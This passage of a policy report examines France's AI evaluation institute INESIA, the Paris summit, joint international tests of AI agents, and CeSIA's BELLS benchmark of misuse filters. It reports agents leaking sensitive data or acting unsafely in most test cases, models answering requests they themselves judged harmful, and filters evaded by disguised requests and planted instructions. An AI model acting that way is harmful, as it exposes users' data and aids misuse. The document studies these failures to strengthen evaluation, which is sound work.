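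The larger gap comes from ANSSI's definition of AI security, which does not cover misuse against third parties or models with unintended aims. A SEPIA certificate for the chatbot would therefore not show whether its base model could help a criminal hack a hospital. CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident response team, does track how attackers use AI. CERT-FR (2026) reviewed threats both from and to generative AI, and called for regular reassessment because attackers' habits change so fast. But such monitoring mostly detects a capability after someone has used it, while tests before a model's release are meant to find it earlier.

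INESIA's programme puts SEPIA under support for regulation and leaves the risks of the most capable models to a separate group of projects.

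## How France came to create INESIA, 2023 to February 2025

Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), by Milo Rignell, urged the government to make AI safety a French speciality. It came out in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT and almost two years before INESIA was created. Its case was largely commercial. Rignell argued that the United States and China had a lead in AI that Europe could hardly close, so Europe should compete on something else. Safety looked promising because safety problems were already holding back general-purpose models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could not stop their chatbots from making factual errors or turning abusive, and whoever solved that problem would presumably have something to sell. The European Union was also about to require anyone selling AI in Europe to make it safe, and Rignell thought these rules might spread abroad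 as the EU's data protection law had.

He also took the dangers of AI seriously. He compared it with nuclear technology, which people can also use maliciously, and warned that giving systems the right objectives would become a major problem as they gained autonomy. He wrote that research on how to specify human preferences for AI was strategic and almost unexplored.

Rignell wanted a 100 million euro project to develop safe general-purpose systems, a world research centre on human preferences (perhaps at an ENS), and two research benchmarks. Rignell also wanted to require publicly funded AI courses to include a module on safety. A future French regulator would work with LNE to let developers check, without legal consequences, how far a new system complied with the law, and would keep a database of AI failures.

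Little of this happened in the form he proposed. Inria's evaluation programme, launched more than three years later, has less than a seventh of the money he wanted for his main project. CeSIA says its Turing Seminar is still the only accredited course of its kind in France. Rignell had credited France with getting general-purpose models into the draft AI Act, but by November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments were arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves.

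His second note, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), relied less on the market. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries including France had agreed to identify and evaluate AI's risks. Rignell argued that governments needed evaluation whatever they thought of regulation. A country with few rules could step in when tests revealed an unacceptable risk, and a country with strict rules could use the results to keep them up to date. He proposed that France open an evaluation centre in 2024, drawing on existing bodies, and later turn it into an authority created by law. The authority would test the most advanced models and help companies manage their risks.

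France more or less carried out the first half of this plan. Inria and LNE reached their agreement in May 2024, and INESIA then brought together a wider group of existing bodies. France has not passed the law that made up the second half.

### Fifteen million euros out of 27 billion

In September 2023 the Prime Minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a commission of 15 experts on AI. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who headed the board of the ENS in Paris. In March 2024 the commission gave President Macron its report, published in English as *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024). The report contained 25 recommendations, which would cost 27 billion euros over five years.

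Recommendation 24 was to give France and Europe a system of public and private bodies for evaluating AI. The commission estimated that this would cost 15 million euros over the plan's five years, or one euro in every 1,800 of its total. It proposed spending slightly more on training creative professionals in AI, and 7.7 billion euros on a European chip industry. The evaluation budget came to three million euros a year, which might pay for 30 engineers but no computing.

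Before anyone can test recruitment software for bias, someone has to decide what counts as unbiased. The commission thought this decision too political to leave entirely to companies, and it wanted auditors independent of the suppliers. It also called red teaming very promising, but noted that experts did not yet agree on what made such an exercise effective or complete.

The commission opposed putting a single French "AI Safety Office" in charge of applying the AI Act. An X-ray machine that uses AI is still a medical device, so the authority that knows medical devices should supervise it. If a single office took over that work, the sector authorities would learn less about AI. The commission preferred to leave enforcement with the sector authorities and give them a shared testing capacity.

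INESIA looks quite like that shared capacity. But this argument is about who should enforce the law on particular products. It leaves open who should test whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon, which is not a natural job for a regulator of medical devices or banks.

The commission wrote little about catastrophic risk, giving about two pages to whether to prepare for an AI more intelligent than humans. It stated in its summary that the AI systems of early 2024 would not lead to the end of humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some". Few of the people worried about extinction would have disputed this, since they were mainly worried about later systems.

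Fourteen experts and five organisations backed a counter-report that called the commission's work a missed opportunity on risk. The budget is good evidence for their view. But the commission's boldest proposal on risk was international and had a much larger budget line. The commission wanted the coming summit in France to found a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. States would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies and others would hold the rest. Such a body would have had more power than any safety institute, but it needed other governments to agree, and the summit did not create it.

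The chairs presented their report to the French Parliament's science and technology office, OPECST, two weeks after its release. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024), Bouverot picked out seven recommendations as particularly important. Their subjects included computing power, a large investment fund, personal data and global governance, but not evaluation.

OPECST was already preparing its own report, which the governing bodies of both chambers had requested in July 2023. Deputy Alexandre Sabatou and senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin wrote the report, *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle*, which appeared in late November 2024. They compared the French strategy with 17 others, reviewed about ten plans for governing AI worldwide, and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the Paris summit. OPECST told the press that AI fed irrational fears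 as much as excessive hopes.

The report came too late to have inspired INESIA. Fabien Le Voyer of Inria said in early 2025 that INESIA's future members had been working together on evaluation for over a year. Parliament therefore seems to have played only a small part in creating INESIA. It would have played a larger one if the government had followed Rignell's plan for an authority created by law, which requires a vote.

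### What it means to have no legal personality

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, six days before the first events of the summit. She said it would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence, according to InDiplomacy. Inria's Le Voyer said the institute had no legal personality and that "no new entity is created". The four members would keep their own identities and follow a common strategy, under the direction of the SGDSN and the DGE.

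INESIA has no legal personality, so under French law it cannot own property, employ people, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. This is common inside the French state and need not be a great handicap. ANSSI has no legal personality either, because it is a service of the SGDSN and acts in the name of the state, but it has a director general, several hundred staff and a budget. INESIA has no staff or head of its own, which matters more than its lack of legal personality.

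Money for INESIA's work has to go to one of its members or come from a steering office's budget. LNE mentions support from France 2030, but such grants normally pay for projects with an end date. For anything else, a member has to take staff time from its other duties, and ANSSI had little to spare. In an opinion on the SGDSN's 2025 budget, the Sénat described falling funding and flat staff numbers, and thought that ANSSI might have to adapt to handle the workload from its new missions.

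INESIA has no posts of its own, so anyone who wants to work on its tests has to get a job at one of its members, which recruit in different ways. Inria fills its permanent research posts through civil service competitions, while LNE mostly hires under ordinary private-law contracts. If INESIA needed a biologist to judge whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, either could hire one, but Inria's recruiters would want to know whether the candidate would publish good computer science, and LNE's would want to know whether customers would pay for the work.

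The arrangement probably causes the most trouble in contracts with AI companies. A company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model will want an agreement on who may use it, who sees the results, and who pays if the model leaks. INESIA can't sign such an agreement, but Inria or LNE could sign for itself, and a ministry could sign for ANSSI or PEReN. If the company signs with Inria alone, ANSSI's attack specialists have no automatic right to use the model, so the agreement has to name them or they need one of their own. A company might also ask whether the results would reach the DGE, whose job includes helping the company's French competitors. An agreement is still possible, and a good standard contract covering all four members would solve much of the problem.

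Public accountability is divided in the same way. The SGDSN answers to the Prime Minister and the DGE to the economy minister, and each member has its own management. A member of Parliament who thinks INESIA has tested too little can question a minister, but INESIA has no director to summon and no line of its own in the state budget for Parliament to debate. A citizen who wants to see a test report has to ask whichever body holds it, and French law exempts documents from disclosure if their release would endanger national defence secrets. The exemption is reasonable for instructions for getting a model to write attack code, but it would be easy to apply too widely because one of the two steering offices is a defence secretariat.

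### The case for pooling

Chappaz defended the design before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she called it a pragmatic approach that pooled the strengths of existing institutes instead of creating and funding another structure. She said the members could already assess the security and transparency of models and their compliance with the AI Act, and could support the private evaluators who would test AI products on the market.

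This argument is strong where the skills already exist. LNE had been running evaluation campaigns for some 15 years, and ANSSI had a network of licensed laboratories. A new agency would have had to recruit from both when qualified people were scarce, and might have spent its first year finding offices and preparing to hire. It would also have duplicated work that the members had to continue anyway.

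The wide scope Le Voyer wanted for INESIA is another reason for pooling. A body responsible for medical software, recruitment tools and chatbots needs more varied knowledge than one that tests a few frontier models, and no single institution in France had all of it. Le Voyer also thought it important to include public researchers, because progress on evaluation required access to the latest science.

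The argument is weaker for subjects in which the members had little expertise to pool. None of the four was known for testing whether models help with biological weapons, or for studying models that deceive their users, so someone would still have to hire specialists in those subjects.

### Means and loyalties

At the same hearing, Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, asked what resources INESIA would have and whether France risked ending up with a "petit observatoire" unable to stand up to the information warfare of the great powers. Chappaz replied by arguing for pooling and gave savings as one of its main advantages, but she provided no budget or staff numbers. Her opening statement had covered data centres, talent and AI in government offices at some length without mentioning INESIA.

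D'Intorni was mainly worried about disinformation, which is only part of what INESIA might study, but her question applies to the rest too. When an institute has no resources of its own, its work competes with its members' existing duties. An ANSSI engineer testing a model will probably have to put the work aside if a hospital suffers a cyberattack. Members with their own priorities may also choose joint projects they would have done anyway. That is efficient if those projects are the most important ones, but otherwise more important work remains undone.

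Institut Montaigne's plan for an authority created by law would have met this objection better, since the law could have given it a mission, a head and a claim on the budget. But it would also have taken longer. The National Assembly had lacked a stable majority since the summer 2024 elections, so a bill might not have passed before the summit, if at all.

The other main objection concerns the two steering offices, which have different priorities. The SGDSN protects national security and is used to secrecy, while the DGE promotes French business. The economy ministry also has ties to the members. PEReN is administratively attached to the DGE, and the ministry helps oversee LNE and Inria.

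If INESIA found a way to make a new French model write working attack code a week before the model's launch, ANSSI would want the flaw fixed at once. The SGDSN might prefer to keep the method secret, perhaps even after the fix. Officials at the DGE might want the developer to launch on time and quietly repair the model afterwards, and the Inria researchers who found the flaw would like to publish. Without a head of INESIA to decide, the disagreement would have to go up to ministers' offices, where delaying a French product is politically damaging and leaving a test unpublished is not.

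Chappaz's own remarks show that this conflict is plausible. She promised the committee that she would make sure France applied the AI Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation, and she presented Mistral as a French champion. She also said that France had always argued for regulating the uses of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Rignell's account of how general-purpose models got into the Act. Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, complained that Europe had weakened its requirements partly to satisfy Mistral. He was talking about the law, not INESIA, but the same ministry now helped decide which models French evaluators would examine.

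Shared steering has some merit, because the SGDSN alone might have kept most results secret and ignored ordinary products, and the DGE alone might have had little interest in hacking or weapons. Inria's claim to be neutral would help if Inria could publish its findings without asking either office. A written rule on who decides about publication would protect the results more than the choice of steering offices.

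### Safety at the Paris summit

The summit that France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025 followed the first at Bletchley Park and a second in Seoul in May 2024. France named it the AI Action Summit, whereas the British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit. Shortly before it opened, one of the organisers told members of Parliament that they wanted to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. They also had a clear economic aim, according to the Assemblée nationale, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI with the help of open-source models and French talent. Bouverot prepared the summit as Macron's special envoy, so the main themes of her commission's report were well represented.

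Trust was one of the five themes, alongside work, innovation, governance and AI for the common good, so safety stayed on the programme but no longer defined the event. Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI infrastructure, the figure that drew the most attention. The European Commission promised to mobilise 200 billion euros across the Union. Governments and companies also backed a new foundation, Current AI, with an initial 400 million euros for AI in the public interest. The foundation resembled the international fund that Bouverot's commission had wanted.

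The French government's list of results on trust included a new ranking of the security of AI systems to guide buyers in high-risk settings, a "Global AI Trust Challenge" from the OECD, and a foundation to spread the methods of Confiance.ai abroad. ANSSI contributed its risk analysis and crisis exercise, and the national safety institutes shared the results of joint tests. This was useful technical work, mostly on reliability and cybersecurity.

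About 60 countries signed the final declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. It commended the two earlier summits for their role in international cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added little to them. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised that before the Paris meeting they would publish plans for handling severe risks, including the point at which they would consider a risk intolerable. The declaration set up no procedure for checking whether they had done so.

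The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the committee's hearing in March, thought the British wanted room to advance. Chappaz nevertheless called the summit an immense success.

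Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who build or study advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted governments to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to require companies to be open about their safety plans. Yoshua Bengio, whose international report the summit had received, also said that world leaders had missed a chance to take the risks seriously. Bengio did not share Amodei's commercial interest in being seen as the responsible developer, and he had just spent a year reviewing the evidence.

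The French government could point to INESIA in reply. Its announcement spared France the embarrassment of hosting the world's AI safety institutes without having one of its own. De Giovanni (2025), writing for the law firm Rimon in *The AI Race*, described it as fulfilling a promise France had made in Seoul. INESIA could also carry out the measurements Amodei asked for, provided it had the people, the money and access to the models.

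It did not answer the rest of the criticism. INESIA had no power to make a company publish its safety plan or hand over a model, and a French institute could not make up for the weakness of an international declaration. Le Voyer also described the institute's breadth as an advantage in the same week that critics were asking for more attention to the most advanced systems. Whether INESIA would give those systems that attention depended on what its members chose to test first.

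## What INESIA has done and planned since 2025

France contributed to a test of AI agents that the International Network published less than six months after the government created INESIA. The test came out on 17 July 2025, when the Network's members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It was the Network's third and largest joint test, and every member except the United States took part.

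The main aim of the test was to learn how to test agents, and the scores mattered less, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. One strand covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other covered hacking.

### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

Suppose the benefits office replaces its chatbot with an agent that can open claimants' files and send emails. A tester would build an imitation file system and mailbox, then write tasks such as answering a landlord who asks how much a tenant earns. The test software records the agent's written reasoning, each file it opens and each message it sends. Evaluators call this record a trajectory, and someone has to read it and decide whether the agent behaved safely.

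Singapore's institute led this strand, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. One open-weight model and one closed model served as agents, and a second open-weight model and a second closed model judged the trajectories. Human annotators then checked the judge models' verdicts in their own languages.

In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas pass rates had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. UK AISI warns that the two exercises used different models and topics and that the dataset was small, so the gap is only a rough indication.

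Some gap is to be expected because an agent has more chances to go wrong. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of acting safely at each step, it will complete a ten-step task without a fault only about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for an equally reliable chatbot answering a single question.

Safeguards worked slightly better in English overall, but in some categories the language made no appreciable difference, and in others they worked less well in English.

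An agent that can't operate the file system may leak nothing and so look as safe as one that refuses to leak. The participants therefore recommended that annotators also record details such as whether the agent's reasoning was consistent and whether it made up facts. They also wanted realistic tools, since a faulty tool spoils the task and an obviously fake one may reveal to the model that it is in a simulation. Translation was harder than for a chatbot because an agent reads the names of its tools, so someone has to decide whether the French version should offer "send_email" or "envoyer_courriel".

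### How far to trust an automatic judge

Reading trajectories takes a lot of time, so evaluators would like a language model to do it. Two judge models disagreed with the human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the models were more lenient than the humans.

Suppose human annotators pass 400 of 1,000 trajectories. A judge model's verdicts differ from theirs on 230, with 180 passed that they failed and 50 failed that they passed. The model's pass rate is therefore 53%, when the true rate is 40%. Running more tasks would not help, because the model would keep making the same kinds of mistake.

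The tester could ask people to read a random sample of 200 trajectories and use their verdicts to correct the model's. The human verdicts alone would give the pass rate with a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. Adding the model's verdicts on any number of further trajectories would reduce this to about 5.6 points at best. Having people read about 90 more trajectories would do the same, so a judge model of this quality saves very little work.

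The participants concluded that judge models can give a rough indication but cannot yet reliably replace people. Newer models are probably better judges, but a tester still needs human readings to find out how much better.

### What France contributed

Only Singapore has a longer list of contributions to this strand than France. France wrote new tasks and tools, as Kenya did, translated the data into French and annotated the results. France and South Korea also repeated parts of the test with different models, judge instructions and temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's output is). France and Australia added measures to their evaluations.

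The repeated tests were probably the most useful part of this work. If rewriting the judge's instructions raises a model's pass rate by ten points, a ten-point gap between two models tested by different institutes may not reflect a real difference between them. UK AISI credits the work to France as a whole, so it is unclear which INESIA members did it.

The British institute led the hacking strand and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They used two open-source models and two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Each agent had ten attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The three partners then varied the settings to see how the results changed.

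Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, partly because one model tended to stop early and the other used the additional tokens unproductively. UK AISI cautions that a low limit could hide the abilities of a stronger model.

How evaluators count attempts also matters. An agent with an average success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The 65% figure is more relevant to a hospital that an attacker can try to hack repeatedly.

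The agents ran into bugs in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and meets bugs in 40% of its 60 failures, its score without the bugs could be from 40 to 64. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, which UK AISI thought more capable models would probably have found.

UK AISI lists no French role in running these hacking tests or analysing the results. That is a little surprising, since one of INESIA's four members is a cybersecurity agency.

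### PEReN and the detection of synthetic content

PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique), the regulators' technical centre, answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). Viginum, the state service that watches for foreign interference online, is helping PEReN and ANSSI with their open-source library for evaluating detectors of AI-generated content.

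A detector estimates whether a generative model produced a text, image, recording or video. It usually learns from labelled examples to recognise statistical traces, such as regular patterns in an image's noise that a camera would not leave. It gives each item a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be to flag the item.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts on a social network are synthetic. A detector catches 90% of these 100 posts and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. On a test set of 10,000 posts, half of them synthetic, the same detector would raise 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, and a company selling it could truthfully say that about 95% of its alarms are correct.

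Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The detector classifies about 95% of the 10,000 posts correctly, but a program that labeled every post genuine would be right 99% of the time.

The detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of genuine posts for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. At that rate, a test on 1,000 genuine posts would produce about nine false alarms, and the margin of error on the rate would be about 0.6 percentage points. The share of correct alarms on the social network could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 74%.

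Viginum might also want to know how much of the content on a network is synthetic. The detector flags 585 of the 10,000 posts, which suggests nearly 6%, about six times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

But an analyst who thought the false alarm rate was 4% instead of 5% would get 2.2%, more than double the true share.

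The evaluations will use public content, probably from social networks, according to LeMagIT. This makes the test realistic, but often nobody can be sure which posts are synthetic. Testers can make their own fakes so that they know which items are synthetic, but a propagandist may use different generators. Platforms also compress images, and users crop them or post screenshots, which can remove the traces a detector relies on.

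A detector's score can go out of date as soon as a new generator appears, so a library that PEReN and ANSSI keep up to date would be more useful than a single ranking of detectors. If all of it were public, developers could train their detectors on the test content and forgers could find out which fakes get through. PEReN and ANSSI could publish the code and keep some of the content secret, as LNE does with its test data.

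### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

INESIA's members worked throughout 2025 without a detailed common plan. In February 2026, INESIA presented a roadmap of eleven projects, divided into three groups and a cross-cutting line of work. The groups correspond to the three tasks in the government's founding announcement: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating how well and how reliably models perform (Decideo, *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*).

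The first group supports regulation and has four projects. Two are the detector library and SEPIA, ANSSI's project on certifying products that contain AI. In another, the DGE holds a quarterly meeting to update members on how the application of the AI Act is changing. This is useful, but it is a small task to count as one of the eleven projects, which vary widely in size.

The remaining project in this group is to give evaluation tools to the French authorities that will enforce the AI Act. There are at least 16, and many will have few people who can test AI. A shared tool could calculate how many cases to test and the margin of error, while each authority supplied cases from its own field. This is close to what Bouverot's commission recommended in 2024. The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems also helps INESIA, because the duties for the listed uses now begin in December 2027,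 the last month of the roadmap.

The second group covers systemic risks. Its first project is meant to counterbalance the developers' own analyses of what their models can do. The members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways to reduce the risks, and build test datasets. They will do the same for agents in a second project, where experience from the joint test should help. The third project is meant to strengthen France's position among the safety institutes.

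Identifying research and building datasets are sensible first steps, but measuring a dangerous capability can take far more resources. Suppose two groups of 30 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, one with a model's help and one without. If 40% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 points, so the study can't show that the model helped. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 154 people in each group. An institute without staff of its own would struggle to organise a study of that size.

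The third group, on performance and reliability, will organise challenges on specific evaluation tasks, open to French and foreign participants. These could resemble the campaigns that LNE ran for speech and translation software, but INESIA has not yet settled the details.

The cross-cutting work includes following new research, holding an annual scientific conference, and building shared software and hardware for testing, with datasets, scripts and rankings of models and agents. These shared testing tools may be the most valuable part of the roadmap. If each member built its own, their results would be harder to compare, and every new project would start with months of preparation.

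INESIA plans to make these components open source. Publishing works well for a test of whether a model summarises French documents accurately, but questions about making dangerous viruses should stay private.

INESIA advises evaluators with limited means to begin with the decision that a test will inform. The regulators' tools fit that advice well, because an authority has to decide whether a product complies with the law. SEPIA also fits, because it informs the decision to certify a product. It is less clear which decisions the rankings or the open challenges would inform.

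### Results since February 2026

Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, said the roadmap gave INESIA a clear and ambitious direction. LeMagIT objected that the most important results had no public deadlines. The criticism is fair, because without deadlines outsiders can't tell whether a project is late. A software library or a set of tools for regulators is routine enough to have a deadline, even though researchers can't promise when they will find a good test for deception.

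Some visible progress has been made since then, including ANSSI's tender for a review of SEPIA, the Network's guide for outside evaluators and Inria's evaluation programme. These steps are useful, but they are only preparation for testing and advice on how to do it.

INESIA does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named frontier model. In the joint test, UK AISI identifies the models only by letters. INESIA may have results that the SGDSN keeps confidential, which would be reasonable for some tests of hacking or weapons. But a French ministry would need to see those results to use them in choosing a model, and a researcher would need them to check INESIA's methods.

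### The agreement with Germany

On 17 July 2026, the French and German governments met in Bonn and agreed that their evaluators of advanced AI models would work more closely together. INESIA, its two steering offices and the German AI Safety and Security Institute were among those involved, according to Alliancy.

The two governments presented the agreement as part of a wider sovereignty policy, linking it to the 2019 Aachen friendship treaty and a 2025 joint agenda on economic and technological sovereignty. A few weeks before Bonn, they had published a common definition of digital sovereignty that covers control of infrastructure, industrial capacity, data and critical technologies. They want Europe to be able to evaluate models itself, without having to leave this to private laboratories or foreign authorities. They also plan to promote their cooperation in the EU, NATO and the United Nations.

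Their declaration did not specify any projects or funding. The two institutes could start inexpensively by repeating each other's tests. If the French institute found that an agent completed 40% of 200 tasks, and the German institute found 52% on another 200 of the same kind, the 12-point gap would exceed the margin of error of about ten points. This would suggest that they had set up the agent differently, and they could look for the cause before either sent its result to the AI Office. Larger projects, such as shared computing or joint studies with human participants, would need a budget.

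Alliancy called INESIA the "future" institute in its report from Bonn, although it had existed for almost 18 months. This could be a mistake, since a later Alliancy article on Inria mentioned the research institute's participation in INESIA without suggesting that INESIA did not yet exist. The word could also mean that the government intends to give INESIA its own legal form, but one adjective is weak evidence for that. Such a change would matter for the agreement with Germany because INESIA could then sign contracts for joint work itself.

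### The Network and the Paris Call

In February 2026 the Network published a statement on where its members agreed about evaluation and which questions were still open. Its new name omits the word "safety" and describes work like LNE's very well, but the Network still seems interested in the more speculative dangers, judging by the role governments have since given it.

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 participants at the Élysée, including the US Treasury secretary and the leaders of eight countries, among them Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also took part, with some company leaders joining by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call.

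The title of the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) uses only the broad French word *sécurité*, while the Dutch government published the English text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The opening paragraphs present safety as a foundation for adopting AI, much as French policy had done since 2025. But the commitments on evaluation cover dangers the French strategy had hardly mentioned. Governments, developers and researchers promised to use the Network's work to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to hacking, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control over AI.

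The signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results, except sensitive ones, in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. The French presidency called the declaration the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, though 16 companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. Government.nl classifies the text as a diplomatic statement, so the signatories could probably ignore these promises without legal consequences.

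The repository would be a good place for INESIA to start publishing evaluations of named models. A common format would also help if it required evaluators to state the settings, the number of attempts and how they checked the judge. The joint test showed that scores are hard to compare without these details.

INESIA may also be able to reach the president through the SGDSN, which prepares defence councils. In mid-October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. The participants were to examine the risks to public bodies and companies and set French priorities, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. The SGDSN could have included INESIA's findings in the papers for that meeting, but outsiders would probably not know because defence councils are confidential.

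## CeSIA's research and campaigns, 2024 to 2026

CeSIA has only about seven staff, but it has published test results for named AI models, which INESIA apparently has not. The results come from BELLS, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for comparing the filters that companies put around language models to prevent misuse. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user. If someone asked the benefits chatbot how to poison a neighbour, a good input filter would block the request even if the model would have answered it.

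BELLS compares two kinds of filter. Some are small models that developers train only for filtering. Others are general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, that a company asks whether a text is harmful.

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) originally proposed tests for well-known failures, emerging failures and future kinds of system. It included an example of the third type, built from records of agents that behaved well or badly in a text-based world. Segerie told Techniques de l'Ingénieur that year that the aim was to see whether automatic control of AI was possible with existing techniques. The two later editions cover only misuse by users, so they don't test whether anyone could detect a model with aims of its own.

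### How BELLS scores a filter

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, collected 990 requests, which they sorted into harmless, borderline and harmful. They also made more than 5,000 disguised versions, of the kind people use to get past safeguards. They then combined each filter's results into one score. The published figures fit the formula

score = ½ × [(D + A) / 2 + (1 − F)]

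where D is the share of plainly harmful requests that the filter catches, A is the share of disguised harmful requests it catches, and F is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both kinds and wrongly flagged 1.5%, for a score of 0.926.

A filter that flagged either everything or nothing would score 0.5. The open-source filter LLM Guard scored 0.70 although it caught almost none of the plainly harmful requests, because it caught 80% of the disguised ones and raised no false alarms. (The ranking table swaps the detection rates for plain and disguised requests, but the breakdown by type of harm indicates that its column headings are switched.) A buyer who looked only at the score could choose a filter that misses a direct question about building a bomb.

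All six general models in the ranking scored higher than all five specialised filters. But the general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful in a separate test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Developers could therefore prevent some misuse by having a model classify each request before answering it.

### The 2026 results

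The latest edition, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), replaces the single score with separate results for detection, false alarms, speed and cost, because a chatbot that must reply at once needs a different filter from a company that reviews conversations overnight. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, up from the 28 systems that Waibl and colleagues reported in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. The test of plain requests has 100 harmful examples in each of 11 categories, such as hacking, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, plus 300 harmless examples.

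Some of the strongest results were:

| Task | Filter | Type | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Model answers | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Model answers | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
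| Disguised requests | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Planted instructions | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The best specialised filters and the best general models show no statistically significant difference on plain requests or on answers. The specialised filters are typically about five times faster, so the benefits office would probably choose one of them.

General models do better on disguised requests. Lakera Guard flagged most of the harmless requests that were worded like attacks, which suggests that it reacts more to the wording than to what the user wants. Whether this is a fault depends on the buyer. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request as harmless whatever its wording, but a bank might be happy to block anyone who seems to be testing its defences.

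No general model caught more than 69% of planted instructions, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had asked these models to look for harm instead.

Newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. In the test of disguised requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for Sonnet 4.5, but the two caught almost the same share of harmful ones (78% and 77%).

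The zeros in the table come from only 300 harmless requests, so the true false alarm rate could still be about 1%. The benefits chatbot might then block 100 of every 10,000 honest messages. The researchers also left out borderline cases, but real claimants would send some, such as a question about housing that mentions a violent husband.

In the first run, a small Mistral model used as a filter caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. This was suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written part of the test. Waibl and colleagues concluded that the filter was picking up traces of a related model's style. When they had a different model reword those texts, the Mistral filter's score fell to 94% while the others hardly changed. Anyone who uses AI to write test questions, as INESIA's members may well do, could run into the same problem.

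The 2026 edition overturns much of the 2025 one. The 2025 title refers to the "bitter lesson", the idea that general capability beats specialised design, which now seems to hold only for disguised requests. Specialised filters may have improved since 2025, but the earlier edition also left out some established ones, such as IBM's Granite. Hadrien Mariaccia, the lead author in 2025, helped to publish the correction, which is to CeSIA's credit.

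Neither edition covers the filters that companies such as Anthropic build around their own models, because outsiders can't test them separately. The 2026 edition also leaves out long conversations, agents and real traffic. The researchers ran the tests of disguised requests only once and checked their own data without independent reviewers.

Three people wrote the 2026 paper, and only Mariaccia works at CeSIA. They did the work through SPAR, a foreign programme in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers, and received a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The OECD lists *BELLS* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a small sign of recognition. A small team can therefore produce a useful public benchmark in France, though this team relied on foreign support.

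### The white paper on research funding

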